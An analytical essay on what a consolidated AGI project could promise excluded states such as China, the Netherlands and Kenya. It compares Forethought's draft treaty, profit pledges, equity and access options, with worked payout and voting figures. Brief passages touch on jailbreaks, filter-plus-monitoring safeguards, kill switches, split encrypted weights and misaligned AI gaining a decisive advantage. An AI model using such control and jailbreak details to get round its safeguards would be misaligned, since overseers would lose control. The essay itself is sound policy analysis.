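# Benefit-Sharing Guarantees for States Outside a Consolidated AI Project

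## Consolidated AI projects and the states outside them

A consolidated AI project is a single effort that holds a legal or practical monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Nobody has set one up. Several writers on AI governance have proposed one, run by the United States alone or by a small group of states, and some of them have also worked out what to offer everybody else. The bargain in its simplest form is that the project builds the most advanced AI, other states agree not to, and those states receive something in return. That something might be money, use of the project's models, or an assurance that nobody will turn the technology against them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, goes as far as a draft treaty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially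 all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.)

A member state helps govern or fund the project. An excluded state is any state outside it, whether it was never invited, could not pay, or refused to join. A benefit-sharing guarantee is a binding commitment to give excluded states part of what the project produces, usually in return for restraint.

### What the project would control

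A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Developers create it in a training run, a computation that adjusts billions of numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without permission. Compute means the processing work needed to train and run a model, and also the chips that do it. Developers measure this work in operations, and the amount varies widely between models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its more speculative estimate for Grok 4, released by the American company xAI that July, is over a hundred times larger.

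Most people have only API access to the strongest American models. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates the practical difference between having a model's weights and having only API access. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with American models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers without needing Z.ai's help or consent, but to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had to send requests to services that host them. Z.ai cannot take GLM-5.2 back from anyone who has a copy. An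 excluded state with only API access would depend on the supplier's continued goodwill.

Proposals that ask excluded states not to build frontier AI usually limit the compute used in a training run, because large clusters of chips are easier to detect than ideas. The limit would not stop all progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap.

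### The case for merging the work, and the fear about it

The case for consolidation starts with competition among the private companies that build today's frontier models. A company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing ground to one that does not. Forethought argues that a monopoly could reduce this racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Time would matter most during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Forethought thinks that being able to pause then, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. A project without close competitors could also ban some especially dangerous uses.

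The other attraction of consolidation is security, because a single project has fewer places to defend than a dozen companies do. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training run. Barnett and Scher (2025) oppose a US national project, but they credit it with central safeguards and limited spread of dangerous capabilities. They wrote their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. Forethought adds that a project with many member governments may be harder to secure than one run by the United States alone, because more actors are involved.

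Barnett and Scher also rate their national project as high-risk for war, loss of control over AI and permanent bad government, and they list an arms race among its main drawbacks. I think this mostly doesn't contradict the claim that consolidation reduces racing, because the two claims are about different races.

Merging the American laboratories would end the race between them. It would not by itself slow the race between the merged project and China, and it could make that race worse, since Beijing would face a rival state openly trying for a monopoly. The overall effect of consolidation on racing therefore depends on whether the states outside the project hold back. The benefit-sharing guarantee is meant to persuade them to do so.

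The main fear about a consolidated project is that whoever runs it will have too much power. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe how the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. Its governing board would decide what its AI systems will and will not do. If an intelligence explosion followed, those systems could quickly pull so far ahead that the board held a decisive strategic advantage, by which they mean a lead big enough for world domination. Even a smaller lead is dangerous for an excluded state if it lets the project break its agreements without serious consequences. MacAskill and Hadshar present their argument as conditional on progress that is fast, lasting and independent of suppliers outside the project, and they claim only that nobody can rule this out.

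MacAskill and Hadshar propose putting several democratic governments in charge. In their toy calculation, if each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that four leaders all want it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. This treats the leaders as independent, which is optimistic because a crisis that pushes one democracy towards strongman rule may well push its allies the same way. The calculation also covers only the members, and a coalition could stay democratic at home while dictating terms abroad. MacAskill and Hadshar observe that a wider coalition would have more hard power, could contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer adversaries able to threaten it. Widening the coalition to protect its members from each other therefore weakens the states outside it. This is one reason they want excluded states to receive major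 benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty.

### Three kinds of excluded state

Excluded states differ in what they would give up by agreeing and in what they could do if they refused, so one offer will not suit them all.

If the project is US-led, its rival is China, the excluded state most able to build frontier AI of its own. Under the bargain, China would have to abandon a working industry. It also has the most dangerous alternatives to joining. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that states facing a world government run by others might steal model weights, take short-cuts on safety to catch up, or attack the project physically. An offer to China has to outweigh both the value of its own programme and its fear of what the project might later do. Forethought would encourage China to join as an ordinary member, but presumes that Washington would not accept it as a founder.

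The Netherlands has leverage even though it does not lead in frontier models, because the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits on advanced chips. Forethought counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the states essential to the chip supply chain, and would give all four a founding seat. If the United States ran the project alone, these states could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI products. They could also try to build a joint programme, which Forethought compares to Airbus. Other states might have similar leverage through scarce talent or cheap energy. A state in this position can ask for a vote as well as a payment, and it does best to ask early, while the project still needs what it sells.

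A state with leverage can be left out of the founding group. Taiwan is home to TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, but Forethought excludes it to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could still apply for ordinary membership.

Kenya has neither a frontier developer nor a chokepoint in the supply chain, so it cannot compete with the project or cut off its parts. It gives up little today by promising not to build frontier AI, and the members gain little from that promise. Its share of the benefits will depend on the members' sense of fairness, their wish to look legitimate, or votes and friendships in other areas of diplomacy. Forethought calls the founding group it proposes unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

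States can move between these positions. Finke considers a country well behind the leaders that acquires enough chips for a training run at a treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest frontier facility so far took around four months to build. A rich state with spare electricity and a willing chip supplier could start to look like a rival within a year, so a guarantee based on its present weakness might not restrain it for long.

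### Who leads in late 2026

The United States leads in AI capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both American, held the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Every frontier model on the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

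A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that the best Chinese models are about six months behind the frontier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly equal in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Earlier, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag for the same two models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. On cyber skills alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of that length for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

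Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, describes the gap between top US and Chinese models as nearly closed, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent. Both compare performance, and a model that is far behind in time can still score almost as well if the tests are too easy. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, which leaves almost no room for a gap to appear. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0.

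Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based that claim on Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in front-end coding tests. This result was real but narrow, and Mowshowitz suspected that the model did better on benchmarks than in practical use. More careful estimates put the American lead at four to eight months. CAISI based its eight-month figure on publicly released models, so it excludes anything companies on either side had not released.

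The lead may now be growing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who say that Z.ai's next flagship model is late. One cause is that American companies have become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if new US chip rules cut off its overseas computing. Each month of lead may also matter more than it used to. Mowshowitz says the gap is fewer months than before, but "the months are denser now" because progress has sped up.

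A six-month lead gives a US-led project little room to slow down. If the project paused for a year while China kept training, it could easily fall behind. The pause would slow China somewhat, since Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil, but relying on that would be risky. Unless the American lead becomes much larger, the time that advocates of consolidation want therefore has to come from Chinese restraint as well as from the lead.

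### What a guarantee would have to achieve

American and Chinese AI companies currently compete with rivals at home as well as with each other. No consolidated project exists, so the guarantees are only proposals, and Forethought describes its draft as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. Three questions about the guarantees matter most. The first is legitimacy, or whether a share of the benefits can justify a monopoly to people who had no say in creating it. The second is incentives, or whether a promised share would make a state such as China less inclined to race, or would merely benefit it while it raced in secret. The third is credibility, or whether the project would keep its promises to China, the Netherlands or Kenya once it held most of the world's AI capability and no longer needed anything from them.

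## What can be promised to an excluded state

A benefit-sharing guarantee binds the giver, usually in return for restraint by the recipient. Selling subscriptions, sending aid and publishing a statement of good intentions are ways a company or government can already try to share the benefits of AI with a country such as Kenya, but they don't bind the giver in this way.

Most writers use the looser term benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, therefore covers discounts as well as treaties. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) counts stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities as part of benefit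 sharing. It also adds the condition that sharing must be safe, so giving every government the weights of a dangerous model would not qualify.

### Sales, aid and pledges

AI already spreads through ordinary trade. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish this passive spread from deliberate schemes to share benefits. A seller owes nothing to people who cannot pay and can leave a market. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere it was sold, which Dennis and colleagues estimate is at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main services in China, Russia or Iran.

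A guarantee is valuable only to the extent that it gives the excluded state more than it could have bought anyway, and the giver can manipulate that baseline. Dennis and colleagues describe a leading state that first restricts trade in AI and then offers to relax the restrictions as a "benefit". The recipient would be accepting restraint in exchange for something it used to be able to buy.

Aid depends on the donor's budget and political will. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. The donor's legislature can cut next year's aid, and the recipient has no claim against the donor.

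Pledges are weaker still. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its principles, and OpenAI's charter opens with broadly distributed benefits, but neither entitles Kenya to anything. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a nonprofit, but Dennis and colleagues note that by January 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop that arrangement to attract investors. A binding treaty can also fail, but it at least specifies what is owed and what counts as a breach.

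### GovAI's three categories, and two more

GovAI's first category is development resources: computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. States could pool compute, as they pool money for particle physics at CERN, or pay for cloud computing for developers in poor countries. One resource alone may do little, since chips are of limited use without engineers. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

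Compute is an awkward benefit to promise in a deal meant to stop recipients from building frontier AI. Kenyan developers, for example, could use it to adapt existing models to Swahili or to local crops, but the same machines and people would also help Kenya if it later decided to break the deal.

An excluded state can also be promised access to finished systems through an app, an API or downloadable weights. Governments can widen access with subsidies or export loans, and companies can charge less in poor countries. Current efforts are small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help countries buy American AI.

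GovAI's last category is financial proceeds, such as a share of profits, tax revenue or company stock. A multilateral fund could buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay out the dividends, so payments would rise with AI profits. Money is the most flexible benefit because the recipient can spend it on AI or on other needs, such as malaria nets.

These categories follow the production of AI from inputs to systems to profits. They leave out security assurances and a say in decisions, both of which a weak state might want from a very strong one. Dennis and colleagues mention both outside their categories. They suggest that a dominant United States might reassure its competitors that their basic economic and security interests are safe, and they call "sharing governance" a possible further form of benefit-sharing.

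A security assurance can be a promise to act, such as defending the recipient in a war, or a promise to hold back, such as not using AI to spy on it. It can also come as equipment, such as missile-warning systems or tools for detecting bioweapons. The project could build its models to refuse orders to attack the recipient, although the recipient would need a way to check this. Rivals sometimes share things that make both safer. For example, the United States gives China satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in orbit.

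The project could also promise a state some degree of participation. It might invite the state to add its own tests to the evaluation of new models, send scientists to work on safety, or receive regular briefings. A vote on whether to deploy a model is a much larger concession.

### How a provider can limit access

"Access to the project's models" could mean many things, because the provider controls many of the settings, including which generation of model it offers. The project might keep its newest model for members and offer excluded states models one to three generations older.

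The value of an older model depends on what the recipient can get for free. ORF Middle East describes DeepSeek's V4 models, released with open weights in April 2026, as a Chinese counter-offer to restricted American AI. The best Chinese models are about six months behind the frontier, so an older American model might be worse than one Kenya can download for free. If a successful bargain led China to stop training frontier models, free alternatives would improve more slowly. The project's older models would then be worth more, but the deal Kenya had signed would have weakened its outside options.

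The provider also chooses how general the model is. A narrow model that diagnoses crop disease is easier to test than a general one and has fewer harmful uses. Filters can achieve something similar without a separate model. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. According to the trade publication VKTR, an older model answers requests that Fable's filters flag. *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the filters also cover attempts to copy the model's capabilities. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) anticipates a system in which different countries receive different versions of the same American AI.

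Monitoring can range from live surveillance of every request to an occasional audit. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. For a foreign government, the same arrangement would mean letting the project read its officials' questions. Tight monitoring reduces the risk of misuse but makes the access less useful, because a prudent ministry would keep its sensitive work off the system.

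A provider can slow a model down or limit how many copies run at once. These limits matter a lot when the models work as agents, because a hundred copies could staff a help desk, while a million could do a large share of a country's office work.

Finally, some forms of access are easier to revoke than others. With an API, the provider can end access at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received at 5:21pm on 12 June, to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic moved to disable both models for every customer the same day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a less fragile arrangement, in which the project would transfer the model to a licensed body in a partner state, which would run it for local users. That proposal is for states taking part in the project, but the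 project could extend it to others. It could then withhold updates, but could not simply switch the model off from abroad.

### The risk of spreading dangerous capabilities

If AI is shared widely, some people will misuse it. Dennis and colleagues worry about intrusive surveillance and biological weapons, and point out that the harm could fall hardest on poor countries, which have fewer means of responding. They also warn that some kinds of sharing would put more developers at the frontier, which could intensify the race.

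Filters help, but Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic therefore combines filters with monitoring to detect successful attacks and shut them down. This works only while the provider controls the servers, so it offers no protection once others have copies of the weights.

A project protecting its monopoly would have reason to withhold much of GovAI's first category. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers limits on the spread of AI chips, of models that could automate AI research, and of the algorithms and data behind them. The limit on models is the hardest to reconcile with benefit-sharing, because a general model useful enough to be worth sharing may also be good enough to help its users build a rival. The project could block use of the model for machine-learning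 work, but ordinary software companies in the recipient state would also lose useful help.

### When a benefit becomes power

Benefit-sharing leaves the relative strength of giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while power-sharing strengthens the recipient relative to the giver, for instance by providing model weights, offensive weapons or a veto. A state that gives up a whole AI programme may not accept benefits alone, because the giver could later change its mind and leave it with neither the programme nor the benefits. The line between benefit-sharing and power-sharing is blurry.

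**Irrevocable equity.** A small non-voting stake in the project is benefit-sharing, but it could become power-sharing if the project succeeds. If profits reached a tenth of world output, an excluded state with 1 percent of the equity would receive a thousandth of world output. At today's prices, that is over $100 billion a year, comparable to Kenya's entire economy, and the state could spend it on armies and data centres. Forethought's draft sets voting shares by equity, so the terms of any gift of shares would have to state whether it includes votes.

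**A defensive cyber model.** *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model, to about 200 organisations after it identified thousands of software vulnerabilities. Attackers can exploit the same vulnerabilities that defenders want to patch, so "defensive" describes the user's intention better than it describes the model. The project could reduce the danger by running the model itself and sending the recipient only patches. Even this would shift power a little, because patches would make it harder for the giver to spy on the recipient.

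**Inference-only compute.** A project might offer cloud computing only for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training a new one. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Controls built into the chips might do this more securely, but they need much more research. Inference can also contribute to training, because developers increasingly train models on data that other models have generated. A modest allowance for hospitals and schools is clearly a benefit, but enough compute to run millions of capable agents would give the recipient a large new workforce, even if it never trained a model.

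Giving an excluded state a copy of a current frontier model's weights is power-sharing, since a state with enough chips could remove the safeguards and keep using the model after breaking the agreement. But the advantage would fade. The Tony Blair Institute warns that national open-source models quickly fall behind the frontier and become obsolete, and a single copy of the project's model would too. Two-year-old weights might be less useful than a model anyone can download for free.

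### What is safe to give and easy to take back

The table compares the main options for a recipient with no frontier programme of its own. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Benefit | Worth to the recipient | Ease of withdrawal | Effect on relative power | Risk of spreading dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cash payments | High for poor states | Easy to stop, hard to recover | Small unless payments are huge | Very low |
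| Irrevocable equity | Uncertain, possibly enormous | Hard | Small at first, perhaps large later | Very low |
| Electricity, internet and technical training | High where these are scarce | Very hard once in place | Small | Low |
| Filtered API access | High if the model beats free ones | Immediate | Small to moderate | Moderate, because filters can fail |
| API access to a cyber model | High | Immediate, but users keep what they found | Moderate | High |
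| Inference-only cloud compute | Moderate to high | Immediate | Depends on the amount | Low to moderate |
| Copy of current weights | Very high, then falling | Impossible | Large | Very high |
| Promise not to use AI against the recipient | High if the recipient believes it | Easy to break | Small | None |
| Advisory seat | Low to moderate | Easy | Small | Low |
| Veto over deployment | Very high | Depends on who controls the servers | Large | Low |

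The safest ways to give a state access to powerful general models are also the easiest to withdraw. Because the project controls the servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, but it can also refuse every request from a country that displeases it. Dennis and colleagues describe how this could lead to coercion. Once a state relies on foreign AI for its economy and public services, the supplier could threaten to cut it off unless it adopts certain policies.

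Some items in the table are exceptions to this pattern. A power station or a trained engineer stays useful whatever the project does next, and neither does much to spread dangerous capabilities. The same is true of money already paid and of finished products of AI research, such as the recipe for a new drug. A narrow medical model might also be safe enough to give away outright. These are the best candidates for a lasting offer that keeps dangerous technology under the giver's control.

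Access to a cyber model is an exception in the opposite direction, because being able to end the access does not make it safe. The provider can cut it off in seconds, but by then a hostile user may have a list of unpatched vulnerabilities.

### Which benefits suit which states

Kenya would gain most from cash, infrastructure and training. Only 37 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and people without internet access can't use an API. Narrow tools for medicine and farming would also help, with less risk of misuse than a general model. But money alone may not satisfy Kenya's government. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that more countries want control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders. An older model running on Kenyan servers would meet some of that demand. Most of the benefits that suit Kenya are safe to give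 and hard to take back, but Kenya has the least leverage to get them.

The Netherlands can pay for AI, so it has more to gain from reliable supply and a say in decisions. American allies already make similar requests. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, argues that trusted allies should get priority access to the most powerful models, and notes that Britain is reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries. Priority may not be enough, since Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) warns that siding with a leading power does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

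Leicht, who writes on AI policy, advises middle powers to use their own models, somewhat below the frontier, and to make deals to import the best models from several suppliers. A consolidated project would rule out such deals, because there would be only one supplier of the best models. The Netherlands would do better to use its early leverage to get a locally hosted model and a vote.

China already has models close to the frontier, so discounted access to American ones would be poor compensation for closing its own programme. Cash would not reduce its fear of the project. Security assurances would address that fear more directly, especially if Chinese inspectors could check how the project trains and uses its models, and joint testing would also help. But inspectors can only report a breach, and by then China might be unable to respond. China would therefore have good reason to insist on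 a veto or a copy of the weights. The United States would be very reluctant to grant either, since a veto would let China halt the project and a copy of the weights would end the American monopoly.

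## The terms that existing proposals offer to non-members

Plans for a US-led project give China neither a veto nor a copy of the weights, so they have to rely on smaller inducements. Forethought has worked these out in the most detail. Its draft treaty would set up a body called Intelsat for AGI, modeled on the satellite consortium. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states could buy in as ordinary members. The benefits for those that stayed outside would depend on whether they were in good standing.

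### Good standing

A non-member has to meet two conditions. It must verifiably not have tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, and it must not have carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against member countries.

The compute limit is about 250 times the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek-R1, so China could keep a large AI industry without breaching it. But China would give up the chance to catch up with the project, because Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members accept the same limit for training they do outside the project, and the project can change the limit as algorithms improve. The draft doesn't settle whether a lower limit would automatically bind non-members too.

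"Aggressive action" is vaguer, and the draft does not define it. It could cover spying or a ban on exporting rare earths. The draft also sets no penalty for a member that attacks a non-member. The project's voters decide who is in good standing, and the draft gives an accused state no hearing or appeal.

Under Forethought's proposal, a state that qualifies gets a fraction of the project's profits. It can buy API access to models that the project chooses to make available, and it can trade in AI-developed products. The members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty and to give it a fair share of "newly valuable resources". Forethought doesn't define these resources, but an intelligence explosion might well make seabed minerals or orbital solar power valuable enough for states to fight over.

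Forethought's summary of the plan describes non-members' API access as "cheap", but the treaty text gives them only the ability to buy it. Whether most Kenyans would benefit at all depends on the price. The chip terms are a bigger problem, because the draft lists the right to buy frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or anything better, as a benefit for members only. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and plenty of countries outside the founding group can buy it today. Even as non-members in good standing, those countries would lose that access and depend on the project's API instead.

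A state that is not in good standing gets none of the benefits, and members exclude it from all AI-related trade. If AI ends up designing or making most goods, this would be close to a general embargo. The state might also lose the promise to respect its sovereignty. The text rules out using AI against "any country's" sovereignty, but it lists this promise among the benefits that states in bad standing do not receive, so a government in that position would be wise not to rely on it.

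### What each state would earn

Forethought reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for countries in good standing. They split half of it equally and half by population.

Suppose the project makes $1 trillion in profit a year and pays all of it out, and 190 countries with 8.2 billion inhabitants qualify. The reserved equity then earns $100 billion. Half is split equally among the countries, which gives each $50 billion ÷ 190, or about $263 million. The other half is split by population, which comes to $50 billion ÷ 8.2 billion, or about $6.10 per person.

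| Country | Population | Equal share | Population share | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $263 million | $61,000 | $263 million | about $26,000 |
| Kenya | 57 million | $263 million | $348 million | $611 million | about $11 |
| China | 1.41 billion | $263 million | $8.6 billion | $8.9 billion | about $6 |

The formula strongly favors tiny states. Tuvalu would receive several times its current national output, while Kenya would receive about 0.5 percent of its output. China would receive about 0.05 percent, which is far too little to buy out a working AI industry. Even if the project's profits grew to $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of world output, China would receive about $106 billion a year, still well under 1 percent of its current output.

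Members may also be entitled to some of this money. Forethought reserves the equity for "all countries" in good standing, and the treaty text gives members every benefit that non-members get, plus others. On that reading, the United States would receive more than $2 billion a year from the reserved equity, on top of the return on its own 52 percent. Excluding the nine founders would raise everyone else's payments by 5 to 10 percent.

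The bigger uncertainty is whether the project would pay out its profits at all. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the project would have obvious uses for the cash. The draft sets no minimum dividend and doesn't list dividends among the major decisions. A simple majority would presumably settle them, and the United States has one by itself.

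### Who has the votes

Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies get no votes. The United States holds 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent is reserved, and the remaining 23 percent is for sale in stages to later members, companies and individuals.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether to turn away a state that wants to join, who is in good standing, and any change to the treaty. Together the founders hold 67 percent, just over the threshold, so if they agree, they can pass any of these decisions even if every other country votes against them.

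The margin is thin, though. The eight smaller founders average just under 2 percent each. If one of average size sided with the outsiders, the remaining founders would hold about 65 percent, and the outsiders could block a decision by voting together.

This is the most generous reading for non-members. The draft doesn't settle whether the reserved equity carries votes. If the project counts only voting shares, any shares that companies buy would also drop out of the count. The table shows how much difference this makes.

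| Which equity votes | United States | All nine founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| All but the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| All but the 23% for sale, because companies bought it | 67.5% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| The founders' equity only | 77.6% | 100% | 0% |

If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States could make major decisions alone. The same would be true on the project's first day, before it had sold any of those shares.

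Forethought's summary of the plan includes a safeguard that is missing from the treaty text: two-thirds of the founding members, or six out of nine, must also agree to a major decision. The United States would need five other founders to strip China of its good standing. The rule protects the founders from the United States, but it helps a non-member only if enough founders support it.

The reserved equity would not give non-members a seat on the board of governors, which consists of countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. China's share of the reserved equity would be about 0.9 percent, and a gift of equity may not count as investment. The plan also limits its physical protections to founders. Their leaders would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

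All these terms are temporary. The draft calls for permanent ones within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the project might have had AGI for years, while the states outside, by keeping their promise not to build it, would have given up their best means of getting good permanent terms. Forethought expects many of the draft's specifics to be wrong, and a negotiator could quickly supply the missing definitions. Setting the permanent terms earlier would be harder, because the founders gain from waiting.

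### Profit pledges and shares for sale

Other writers would share profits without asking for restraint. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding pledge to give away part of any windfall, long before they know who will earn one. Dennis and colleagues class such pledges as voluntary corporate initiatives.

The pledge, like a progressive income tax, applies higher rates to higher bands of profit. In the illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It owes 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that.

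If world output is $120 trillion, a company with $1 trillion in profit would pay 1 percent of everything above $120 billion under the Windfall Clause, or $8.8 billion. Forethought's 10 percent equity stake would yield $100 billion from the same profit. The Windfall Clause pays more only when profit exceeds about $2.3 trillion. At $12 trillion, it yields about $2.2 trillion, against $1.2 trillion from Forethought's stake. The clause is therefore a good deal for the rest of the world only if AI transforms the economy rather than merely becoming a very profitable industry.

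An excluded state gives up nothing under the Windfall Clause, but it has no claim of its own to the money, which is for humanity in general. Who should receive the money is left largely open. It is also unclear what would happen to a company's pledge if a government merged that company into a national project.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let foreigners buy a share of the profits instead of waiting to be given one. A private company, probably American, would develop AGI, and investors anywhere, including rival governments, could buy its stock, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. In one version, there is a single company, and governments help it, for example by keeping advanced chips from its competitors. This would be a consolidated project in corporate form. Bostrom does not choose between this version and one with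 several competing companies, which is closer to the current situation.

Buyers don't have to promise any restraint to receive dividends, but their voting power might depend on their citizenship. Bostrom imagines ordinary shares with one vote each, which anyone could buy, and other shares with 10 or 1,000 votes, which might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The numbers are illustrative, but under such a system a small fraction of the shares could carry most of the votes. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1 percent would cast 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 percent.

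The host government could still regulate the company and stop it from deploying a model, but would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or make foreigners sell their shares.

An obvious objection is that poor people can't afford shares. Bostrom replies that they would do even worse under a purely American project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership, and would be 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else. This is a fair argument against a purely national project, but a weaker one against Forethought's draft, under which Kenya would receive over $600 million a year without investing anything.

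A meaningful stake could also be expensive. If the company were worth $2 trillion, 1 percent would cost $20 billion, more than a tenth of Kenya's annual output. Because that price would already include the profits that other investors expected, buying shares would protect Kenya against being left behind but would not transfer any wealth to it.

### Chips and models for states that accept regulation

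*Chips for Peace* (2024), a later essay by O'Keefe, does attach conditions to the benefits. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips from states that might undercut the rules, probably including any that refused to adopt them. O'Keefe doesn't propose merging the developers, so a state that joined could still build frontier AI under supervision. The benefits would compensate it for the cost of regulation, but the essay is a sketch and gives no amounts.

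Haydn Belfield also ties chips to regulation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and adds a joint project funded by the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts partner countries into three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, and affects how much technology it receives and how early it gets access. The United States would make the decisions. Belfield expects it to reject any voting rule that could lead to gridlock or leave it outvoted, so allies would have to rely on consultation and the threat to leave.

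States outside this partnership get no share of what it produces. Belfield raises their case only in a footnote, which gives the moral argument that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should share in the gains. Belfield adds that many treaties are closer to trades, such as those that give poor countries a share of the benefits from their genetic resources. In an AI deal, those countries might offer training data or help prevent misuse on their territory. Belfield leaves it to further research to determine how much this is worth.

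The other institutions the paper proposes would do more for Kenya. An international AI agency would carry out inspections and promote access and benefit-sharing. Countries whose regulation it had certified could import advanced chips. But Belfield also suggests that chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the joint project, which would pass on the previous generation to bodies in participating states. If that happened and Kenya's regulation were certified, Kenya would be allowed to import advanced chips but would have no one to buy them from.

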